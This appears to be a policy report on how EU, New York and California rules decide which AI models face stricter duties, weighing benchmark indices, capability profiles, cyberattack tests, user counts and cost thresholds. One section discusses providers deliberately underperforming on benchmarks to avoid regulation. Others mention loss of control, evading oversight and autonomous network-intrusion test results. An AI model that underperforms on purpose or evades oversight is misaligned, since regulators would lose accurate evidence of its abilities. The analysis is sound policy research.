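| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | Apparently some in February 2025 |
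| HumanEval | Short programming problems | Plausibly none by May 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of 500 tasks | Repairing faults in real software | Not discussed |
| MLE-bench, a "lite" selection | Machine-learning engineering | Not discussed |

The last two benchmarks require the model to work as an agent with software tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried their method on only the first four.

### Turning four scores into one

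Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds that shared pattern. It treats each model as a point on a graph with one axis for each benchmark. If scores rise and fall together, the points form a long, thin cloud, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is a weighted sum of its scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible.

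A small example shows the steps. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Knowledge | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | −1.97 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 0.35 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 1.62 |

The first step puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The knowledge scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so 50, 60 and 70 become −1, 0 and 1. The science and mathematics scores also become −1, 0 and 1, while the coding scores become −1, 1 and 0.

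The analysis then finds the weights that spread the models' combined scores out most, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Knowledge, science and mathematics rank the models identically here, so each gets a weight of 0.54. The coding ranking only partly matches theirs, so coding gets 0.35. Model B is average on everything except coding, where it is one standard deviation above average, so its combined score is 0.35 × 1 = 0.35. If the regulator chose B as the reference model, the stricter rules would cover B and C but not A.

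Coding has a lower weight only because its scores agree less with scores on the other tests, not because anyone has judged it less important. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might well want to give it more weight.

Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the same steps to 33 real models and obtained this formula, in which each benchmark score is a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

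The formula already converts the four benchmarks to a common scale, on which they count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%. The study therefore also offers a simpler version, a weighted average between 0 and 1, which its authors think would lose very little accuracy.

DeepSeek-V3 was among the 33 models:

3.27 × 0.551 + 2.60 × 0.763 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

The study's unrounded weights give 1.83, the fifth-highest score.

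### How the reference model decides the outcome

The table gives the study's results for six of the models. The last column shows how many of the 33 models would fall under the stricter rules if the regulator chose that row's model as the reference.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 | 2 |
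| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 61.1% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 2.10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.78 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | 10 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an arbitrary example of a reference model for February 2025. With that reference, the test easily covers DeepSeek-V3, although V3's training compute is only a third of the EU's threshold. They thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference by July 2025. Their data include neither model, but they do include o1-preview, an early version of o1. With o1-preview as the reference, V3 falls well short.

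The study recommends setting the threshold between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. To follow that advice, a regulator must already know which models count as most advanced. The analysis ranks models but can't show where that group ends, and the top ten scores have no obvious break. The study leaves that decision to the regulator, to be made on legal, policy and risk grounds.

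The study suggests testing models in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would drop models that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only the remaining models would take the expensive agent tests. In the study's data, MMLU-Pro alone rules out 19 of the 33 models. All nine models at or above GPT-4o's score pass both stages.

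One of the 19 is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and finished third from last overall, with a score of −2.66. It kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. R1 is V3 with extra training, so a working test should have given it at least V3's score of about 1.83. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the fault and call their test a proof of concept. Still, the first stage of their procedure would have cleared R1, which is one of the models that such a test most needs to catch.

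Other entries also look wrong. The data list Llama 2 7B, a small early model from Meta, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. A few missing scores were filled in by calculation, which may explain this. Faulty entries affect the averages and weights for every model, so a regulator would need clean data and a new formula before classifying any model.

### Close calls and used-up benchmarks

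Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes to the data would change the ranking. They report Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When they left out MMLU-Pro, tau was 0.913, which means 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped order. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the scores had about the same effect. Leaving out two of the four benchmarks lowered tau to between 0.80 and 0.88.

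The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but whether a law covers a model depends on which side of the threshold it falls. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o. An extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would lift it over the threshold, and ordinary variation between test runs could be that large. The method works well for models far from the threshold, but a regulator would need repeated tests, or some judgement, for those near it.

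Saturation is a bigger problem. The maximum score is 4.90, for a model that answers every question correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini, the top model in the study, scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5 and 97.0% on HumanEval in early 2025. Developers have had almost two years to improve on it, so the leading models of December 2026 would probably all score close to the maximum. The formula could still show that a model had passed GPT-4o, but it would do little to identify which models are now the most advanced.

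The study's definition of saturation might also miss some saturated benchmarks. Some GPQA-diamond questions may have wrong answer keys or no answer. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were faulty, the best models could level off near 95% and never come within one point of the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator set a lower maximum in such cases.

Under the proposal, the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions would be revised every six months. Raising the threshold would free older models from regulation as frontier models, which the Act's compute presumption does not clearly allow. The timetable would be tight if each revision needed a delegated act, because the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to one. A developer planning a long training run would also not know which tests its finished model would face.

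### Leaked questions, test conditions and deliberate low scores

Providers can test their own models only if the questions are public, but public questions can end up in training data. A model may then remember an answer without being able to work it out. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from MATH, the collection that includes MATH-level-5. Leaked answers raise scores, so they would tend to put a model in the stricter tier by mistake. The paper suggests that the regulator keep some questions hidden to detect this. Providers couldn't test their own models on those, so the regulator would have to run that part of the test.

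Scores are also comparable only if everyone tests the same way. The study's instructions let a model write out its reasoning but give it no worked examples. The MMLU-Pro score comes from one run, and the other three benchmark scores are each the average of three runs. For agent tests, the model gets a command line, Python and a file-editing tool. The instructions set no token limit, though R1's failure shows how much a limit can matter. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested models on a simulated cyberattack, it plotted their progress against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million.

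Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the test needn't measure a model's best performance, because the regulator only has to compare models with one another. That works if every model gains about equally from extra tokens and better tools. Reasoning models gain more, so a tight limit on tokens or tools would favour older designs and could change the ranking.

A provider that wanted to avoid regulation could make its model weaker on the chosen benchmarks, or test it in a way that hides some of its ability. The study proposes several safeguards:

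- Detailed instructions would leave little freedom in the question-and-answer tests, though more in the agent tests.
- Providers could not train on the test questions, whether to raise scores or to lower them. Statistical checks and whistleblowers could reveal violations.
- If the regulator got a much better result with the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

The study also relies on reputation. Customers see the same benchmarks, and a low score makes a product look poor, which should discourage a provider from hiding a large part of its model's ability. The deterrent is weaker near the threshold, where a provider could keep a model out of the tier by giving up one or two percentage points, and few customers would notice.

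### One number or a profile of abilities

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which appeared in late 2025, also gives each model a single number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a standard version:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests, provided that other models' results connect those tests. A regulator could therefore replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one and keep the same scale. By contrast, the Joint Research Centre study's formula works only for its four benchmarks.

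The ADeLe Team, researchers who developed a competing method, object that the index's scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the collection, and these change every few months. If a law used the index, a model's legal status could change because somebody had tested other models. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the scale between official updates.

They have a deeper objection to principal component analysis, which detects only abilities on which the models in the sample differ, so an ability that all or none of them have doesn't affect the result. If a new model were the first that could plan a complex cyberattack, a formula calculated before its release would give that ability no weight. The team also points out that separate analyses have found one, two or three main factors in models' abilities, depending on the models and tests used.

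The study's data partly support this criticism. The main factor explains 69% of the variation in scores, and the next two explain 18% and 6%. The single score therefore leaves out almost a third of the variation, although the faulty test runs probably account for some of that third.

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts with abilities that researchers define in advance. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used 18 scales for skills such as reasoning and attention and for several kinds of knowledge. They rated each of 16,108 test questions on how much of each ability it requires. To assess a model, they run it on the questions and plot how its success rate falls as the demands rise, which gives a profile of 18 ability levels. The ratings describe the questions, so they stay the same when new models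 appear. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls them "absolute demand scales".

The profiles also help predict results on unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one it got wrong, a predictor based on the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success about 85% of the time. For o1, the figure was 81%. Guessing would give 50%.

ADeLe can also show which abilities a benchmark tests. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those that their questions required. For MMLU-Pro, the first test in the study's staged procedure, only 17% of the abilities in the two groups combined appeared in both.

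But a regulator that needs a yes or no would still have to combine the 18 numbers. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by members of the ADeLe team, applies the method to classifying models as general-purpose. It reduces the profile to four areas and compares several kinds of average, some of which penalise a weak area more heavily, but does not prescribe a formula or a threshold. A single score is good enough for ruling out models that are clearly behind, but a profile would help more in disputed cases because it shows where a model is strong.

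### General skill and dangerous capability

A model can be weaker than its rivals overall and still be unusually good at something dangerous. Another companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), therefore recommends adding a second trigger based on tests for specific harms. These tests cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.

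Because such tests are expensive, Vanschoren proposes two stages. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap test of general ability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to the full safety tests if they scored above a threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis. Splitting the tests this way weakens the second trigger, because a mediocre model with unusual knowledge of dangerous biology could score below the threshold and never take the biological weapons test.

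Safety benchmarks also differ in what they measure. AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, measures how well a model resists harmful requests, so a very capable model can score well by refusing them. The Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, so a trigger that fits its approach would have to measure what the model can do without them.

Common benchmarks contain little direct evidence of this kind. Prandi and colleagues took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, match them to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice, a guide to meeting the Act's duties. They had first tested several models on 597 questions that experts had labelled by hand, and Gemini's labels matched the experts' most closely.

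| Capability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Most of the relevant questions concerned tendencies, above all the tendency to state false information, which accounted for an average of 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions. Prandi and colleagues counted wrong answers to ordinary factual questions as false information, so even this coverage is shallower than it looks.

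The totals need some caution. Their count of 115,700 questions for MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, appears to be several times the size of the actual test and probably includes practice questions supplied with it. None of the six benchmarks is in the study's proposed basket, and Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding tests such as HumanEval. The zeros are still informative because they come from a very large collection.

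A general benchmark can still predict a dangerous ability it doesn't test, if benchmark scores and that ability rise together. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. This supports using general scores to decide which models need closer testing, though it doesn't show that the scores can replace those tests.

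### A cyberattack test as a trigger

The institute's latest results illustrate the value of testing directly for dangerous capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. The designers made the network more secure than an earlier one and did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

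The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for a trigger based on capability because the result then shows what the models can do rather than what the public versions allow. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so it is harder to say how the model would do against a well-defended company.

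Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results on a different test, FrontierCyber, which uses challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. A legal trigger would therefore have to name the exact test and conditions, because "able to carry out cyberattacks" could describe very different levels of skill.

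Dangerous-capability tests become saturated too. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models were completing a harder attack on every attempt. Running such a test may cost only $50, but experts have to build a new network whenever models can reliably complete the old one.

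OpenAI already uses a trigger of this kind in its own safety policy. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. While still testing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. The definition describes a harm directly, but words such as "many" are open to interpretation, and the company applies the definition to its own products.

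Unlike the reference-model test, OpenAI's standard is absolute. If the regulator replaces the reference model every six months, a model that can break into company networks could leave the stricter tier because newer models are better, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A fixed test of dangerous capability would keep it covered, but the number of regulated models would grow as more developers caught up. The Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, so a fixed test would fit more easily among the criteria for designation than in that definition.

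### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

Test scores could also help decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission's guidelines use a rough threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

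Their preferred method compares ADeLe profiles in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at level 3.0 in all four areas and a modification moves it to 3.1, 3.1, 3.2 and 4.2. The differences add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.6. If the regulator had set the limit at 1.5, the modified model would count as new. Small changes in the same direction add up, so a company could not avoid the limit by modifying the model in several steps, as long as the regulator compared the result with the original.

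An alternative method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It adjusts for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 60%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5. This method is better at finding changes in a narrow subject, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act concerns models that can do a wide range of tasks.

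A behavioural test could detect changes like DeepSeek's reasoning training, which stayed below the one-third compute threshold. A profile would show the gain in mathematics however little compute it took. Whether the gain made R1 a new model would depend on the limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers. If the limit were so high that only broad changes exceeded it, a large improvement in one area might not be enough.

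Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider substitutes that are easier to measure, such as the compute, money or data used in the modification. They find no reliable way to estimate the change in behaviour from any of these. Some training methods achieve more with the same compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They recommend experiments on the most common methods before a regulator sets limits. The Commission's one-third threshold is not based on such experiments, so nobody knows how large a change in behaviour it represents.

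The profile method can also miss changes that matter for safety. Someone could train a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests while leaving its abilities almost unchanged. The distance between the original and modified models' profiles would then be close to zero, although the modified model would be much easier to misuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding the model's tendencies to the profile, but leave that for future work.

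## A proposed European test based on user numbers

A model with ordinary benchmark scores can still influence millions of people if it is popular. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission consider a model's number of business and individual users when deciding whether to designate it.

### The two user criteria

Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concern users. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Commission presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

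The presumption covers only market impact, so a model with 10,000 business users doesn't enter the stricter tier automatically. The wording also refers to access rather than use. If a cloud company with 10,000 business customers in the EU added a new model to its catalogue, the model would apparently meet the threshold before anyone had used it. The threshold is low enough that any large developer could meet it.

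It is unclear whether a model's reach could justify designating it if it lacks advanced capabilities. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to such capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh conclude in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) that a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. On that reading, a bias that all chatbots share would not count, however many people used them.

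Hacker and colleagues think the law is wrong on this point, because older and weaker models have already done serious harm. Their examples include people using image generators well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures. Still, the definition is in the binding part of the Act, and a recital can only help interpret it. A designation based on user numbers alone would be open to challenge in court. Using them to support evidence of capability would be safer.

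### Why wide use might be a risk

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) wrote another of the six Joint Research Centre studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They are more confident that the Act allows reach to count as one factor among others. They are concerned with risks that exist only because many people use the same model. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how it is framed. The effect on each person may be small and gradual, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion.

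Most of these risks come from bias. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, use gender stereotypes in stories, favour American customs or give misleading answers about climate change. None of this requires a frontier model or a malicious user.

The study concedes that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so these risks are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. But it argues that they are almost certainly causing harm already, because so many people use these models. It supports this with reasoning and examples but does not measure how far any model has changed its users' opinions.

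The proposal would also miss some risks of the same kind. If five chatbots shared a political bias and split the public among them, the effect on society could be as large as that of one dominant chatbot, yet each might stay below the threshold. Röttger and colleagues consider only single models because the Act regulates models individually. They also leave out models with few users in critical settings such as hospitals or power grids.

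The duties of the stricter tier don't fit these risks very well. The EU's code of practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and only the last of these comes close to bias. Röttger and colleagues, working from a draft of the code, found most of its duties general enough to apply to bias, since a provider's risk report could include tests for it. But a regulator that designated a model only for its popularity would also impose security duties that have little to do with that reason, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, which does nothing to reduce gender stereotypes.

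### How the count would work

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. Typing a question into a chatbot counts, but reading an article that a model wrote or having a spam filter sort one's email does not. Without this limit, almost every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

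The company that makes a model available to users would do the counting, whether or not it developed the model. The study calls this company the provider, but the AI Act uses that word differently, so "host" is clearer here. Each month, a host would report up to three numbers for each model:

| How people use the model | What the host counts | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| App or website with accounts | Registered users who send more than N requests | Some people have several accounts |
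| App or website without accounts | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API, a connection through which other software uses the model | Customers who make more than N requests | One customer may run a product with many users |

The regulator would choose N. The study suggests setting N above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would then add up the numbers reported for each model and compare the total with a threshold.

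The proposal has two thresholds. The first determines which hosts must report. The study estimates that it will be in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of hosts, and the regulator could adjust it to cover, say, 90% of all use or the 100 largest hosts. The second determines when a model's reach counts as a factor in systemic risk, and the study suggests millions of users. The study gives no exact figures because nobody has the data to set them, so it proposes starting the reporting several months before fixing the thresholds.

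The proposal depends on these reports, but Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the EU to demand them, which is a serious gap. They reject public signs of popularity, such as downloads and news coverage, because these don't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

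### Downloads, borrowed models and routing

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can host it, and the developer may never learn who does. Under the proposal, the hosts would therefore report their user numbers. Hosts below the reporting threshold would still be missing from the total. If the threshold were 5,000 users, for example, 400 hosts with 4,000 users each would leave 1.6 million people uncounted. According to the study, a few large hosts will probably serve most users, in which case the undercount would be modest. The proposal also leaves out individuals who run a model only for themselves.

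Products built on another company's model cause the opposite problem. If a travel company connects its booking assistant to a model through an API, the model's host sees one customer, even if a million people use the assistant. Under the proposal, the travel company would report those users itself. People who use the same model through several products would then be counted more than once. Röttger and colleagues think the overall effect is negligible, but they have no data on it, and it could matter for a model near the threshold.

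Some products, such as search engines that show AI-written summaries above their results, are hard to classify. These summaries probably count as direct interaction, since the user types a query and a model responds. The classification matters because Google Search alone has 364 million monthly users in the EU.

Many apps also route each request automatically to one of several models. Suppose N is 5 and a user sends 12 requests a month to an app that divides them equally among three models. Each model receives four, so the user doesn't count towards any of them. A company could lower its counts this way without losing any customers. The regulator could make this harder by counting all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model, as the Commission's guidelines do. The study's example of a model is a single dated version of GPT-4o, and counting each version separately would make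 the problem worse.

A reach test would almost entirely miss a model that its developer uses only internally. The proposal counts employees who use a private model, but a developer with 5,000 employees would report at most 5,000 users. If such a model helped to automate AI research or escaped its developer's control, its low user count would not mean that the risk was low.

A model has no users to count before its release. Recital 111 says thresholds could take account of the number of users a model "may affect", which allows for forecasts, but a forecast is much easier to dispute than a count. Waiting for a real count is tolerable when the concern is biases that influence people over months or years, but not when it is dangerous capabilities.

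### What the Digital Services Act shows about self-reported counts

The EU already regulates online services by user numbers. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These services must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to elections or minors, and pay for independent audits. Companies publish their own counts every six months, and the Commission can ask how they calculated them. In its 2025 report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, the Commission concluded that the threshold was working well.

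Self-reporting was enough for the first 19 designations, in April 2023. Most of those services were far above the threshold. Counts have been less reliable where a company was near it or had a reason to report a low number:

| Service | Lower count | Higher count | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 33 million, from the company | Above 45 million, from the Commission | The Commission judged the company's method flawed |
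| Zalando | About 30 million, from the company | More than 83 million, from the Commission | Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products |
| LinkedIn, 2023 | 41.9 million logged-in users | 122 million logged-out visits | Many people use the site without logging in |

Euronews (2023) reported that the Commission used other data sources to reject Pornhub's figure. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA* gives an estimate of around 75 million EU users from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. Pornhub wants an audit of that estimate too. A regulator checking an AI model's user count would have less evidence, because outside firms can't observe API calls or a company's private copy of a model the way they can estimate website visits.

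LinkedIn's own two figures, given in Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023), fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If a rule refers only to "users", each company can choose its own definition. The study's proposal is better here because it specifies the action, the number of requests and the period.

Zalando sells its own goods and hosts other sellers, and only hosting those sellers makes it a platform. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains that the court let the Commission count all 83 million visitors because the company couldn't separate those who had seen other sellers' goods from those who hadn't. A similar rule would suit AI apps that route users between models. If a host couldn't show which model had answered which user, the regulator could count all the app's users towards every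 model in it. That would give the host a good reason to keep proper records.

A model's status can also change as its user numbers rise and fall. Under the Digital Services Act, a designation ends only after the service has spent a full year below the threshold, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Röttger and colleagues expect the regulator to reassess models every month, so without a similar waiting period, a model near the threshold could repeatedly enter and leave the stricter tier.

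### ChatGPT and Gemini

Designation can be slow even when nobody disputes that a service is above the threshold, as happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI publishes a count of EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. The count was 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The next figure, published in October 2025, was 120.4 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later, on 31 August 2026, when the reported count was 159.1 million. It first had to decide whether a chatbot that sometimes searches the web is a search engine. ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

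The latest count in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* is 185.6 million users for the six months to 30 September 2026, about two-fifths of the EU's population. It still covers only ChatGPT search, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. A model that served one in twenty of the people counted would have more than nine million users, enough to meet a threshold in the millions.

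It is harder to tell whether Google's Gemini would meet the test. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026, does not include Gemini as a separate service, so it gives no count of Gemini's EU users. But Google could also use a Gemini model to write the summaries in its search results. If those summaries count as direct interaction, a model that wrote them for one in twenty of Google Search's EU users would reach about 18 million people.

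The test would therefore cover ChatGPT's main models and could well cover Gemini's, but the most advanced of these are probably above 10^25 FLOP already. It would matter more for small, cheap models that answer large numbers of routine requests, and for popular older models. The legal objection from Hacker and colleagues is also strongest for these models, because they are not among the most advanced.

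### Counting DeepSeek-V3's users

Nobody could count all of DeepSeek-V3's users. DeepSeek can count the users of its own app and API, and each outside host can count its own customers. But a business can also download the model and run it privately without registering with anyone, so even the figure of 10,000 registered business users is hard to apply. Personal copies matter less because V3 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

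The regulator would also have to decide which models count as V3. R1's users would probably count, and so would users of another company's modified copy, unless the changes made it a new model. Each company offering a modified copy would have to know, and report, that its product was based on V3.

Reports from the largest hosts would give a minimum number of EU users, once the regulator had checked for people counted twice. If that minimum were several million, the regulator wouldn't need to find the rest. If it were a few hundred thousand, the true number could still be much higher. In either case, DeepSeek's legal duties could depend on the customers of companies it has no contact with, a problem that a compute threshold doesn't create.

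## New York: the training-cost test that was replaced

Developers can estimate training cost in advance, unlike user numbers, and legislators in two American states have tried to use it as part of a trigger for regulation. California's vetoed SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, contained a similar test when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the cost test with a test of the developer's revenue.

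### How California's bill gained a price

SB 1047 at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well as a 10^26 model would have in 2024. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics worried that many models would soon pass the compute threshold and that the performance clause would eventually cover small models. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped the performance clause and added the $100 million condition. "We're not looking to cover startups," he explained, as quoted in Transformer's *Wiener*.

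The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this severely weakened the bill. The performance clause was also the only part that might have covered an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3.

In August 2024 Wiener also added the $10 million minimum for companies that fine-tune someone else's covered model. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents this as protection for open-source developers, since no agency could change the figure.

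As a result, the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) has a gap. It made developers responsible for derivatives of their models, but a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy altered for $1 million was neither a covered model nor, in most cases, a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, but it matters because cheap fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. An Assembly committee had already cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to begin doing so.

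*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also explains who could adjust the thresholds. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million. The committee offered this as a reassurance, but warned that if training a model with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

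The only automatic adjustment to the threshold was for inflation. Consumer prices usually rise while the price of a computing operation falls, so each year it would have taken more computation to reach the threshold.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The New York bill, which was already in draft, kept the $100 million figure but tried to deal with one kind of smaller model.

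### Three dollar figures in the RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that all the major developers received a first draft in August 2024 and commented on it, with a second round of comments in December. The bill appeared in March 2025 as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The legislative tracker Open States lists two revised versions in June, before both chambers passed the bill on June 12.

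Hochul signed the passed text, which has the same title (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)). The table compares both versions with the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Bill of March 2025 | Version signed in December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, or distilled from such a model | The same, but a distilled model must cost over $5 million | A foundation model over 10^26 operations |
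| Developer with the full duties | Has trained a frontier model costing over $5 million, and has spent over $100 million on frontier models in total | Has trained a frontier model, and has spent over $100 million on frontier models in total | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and had revenue over $500 million in the preceding year, with affiliates |
| Must report its compute cost | Every year | No | No |
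| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

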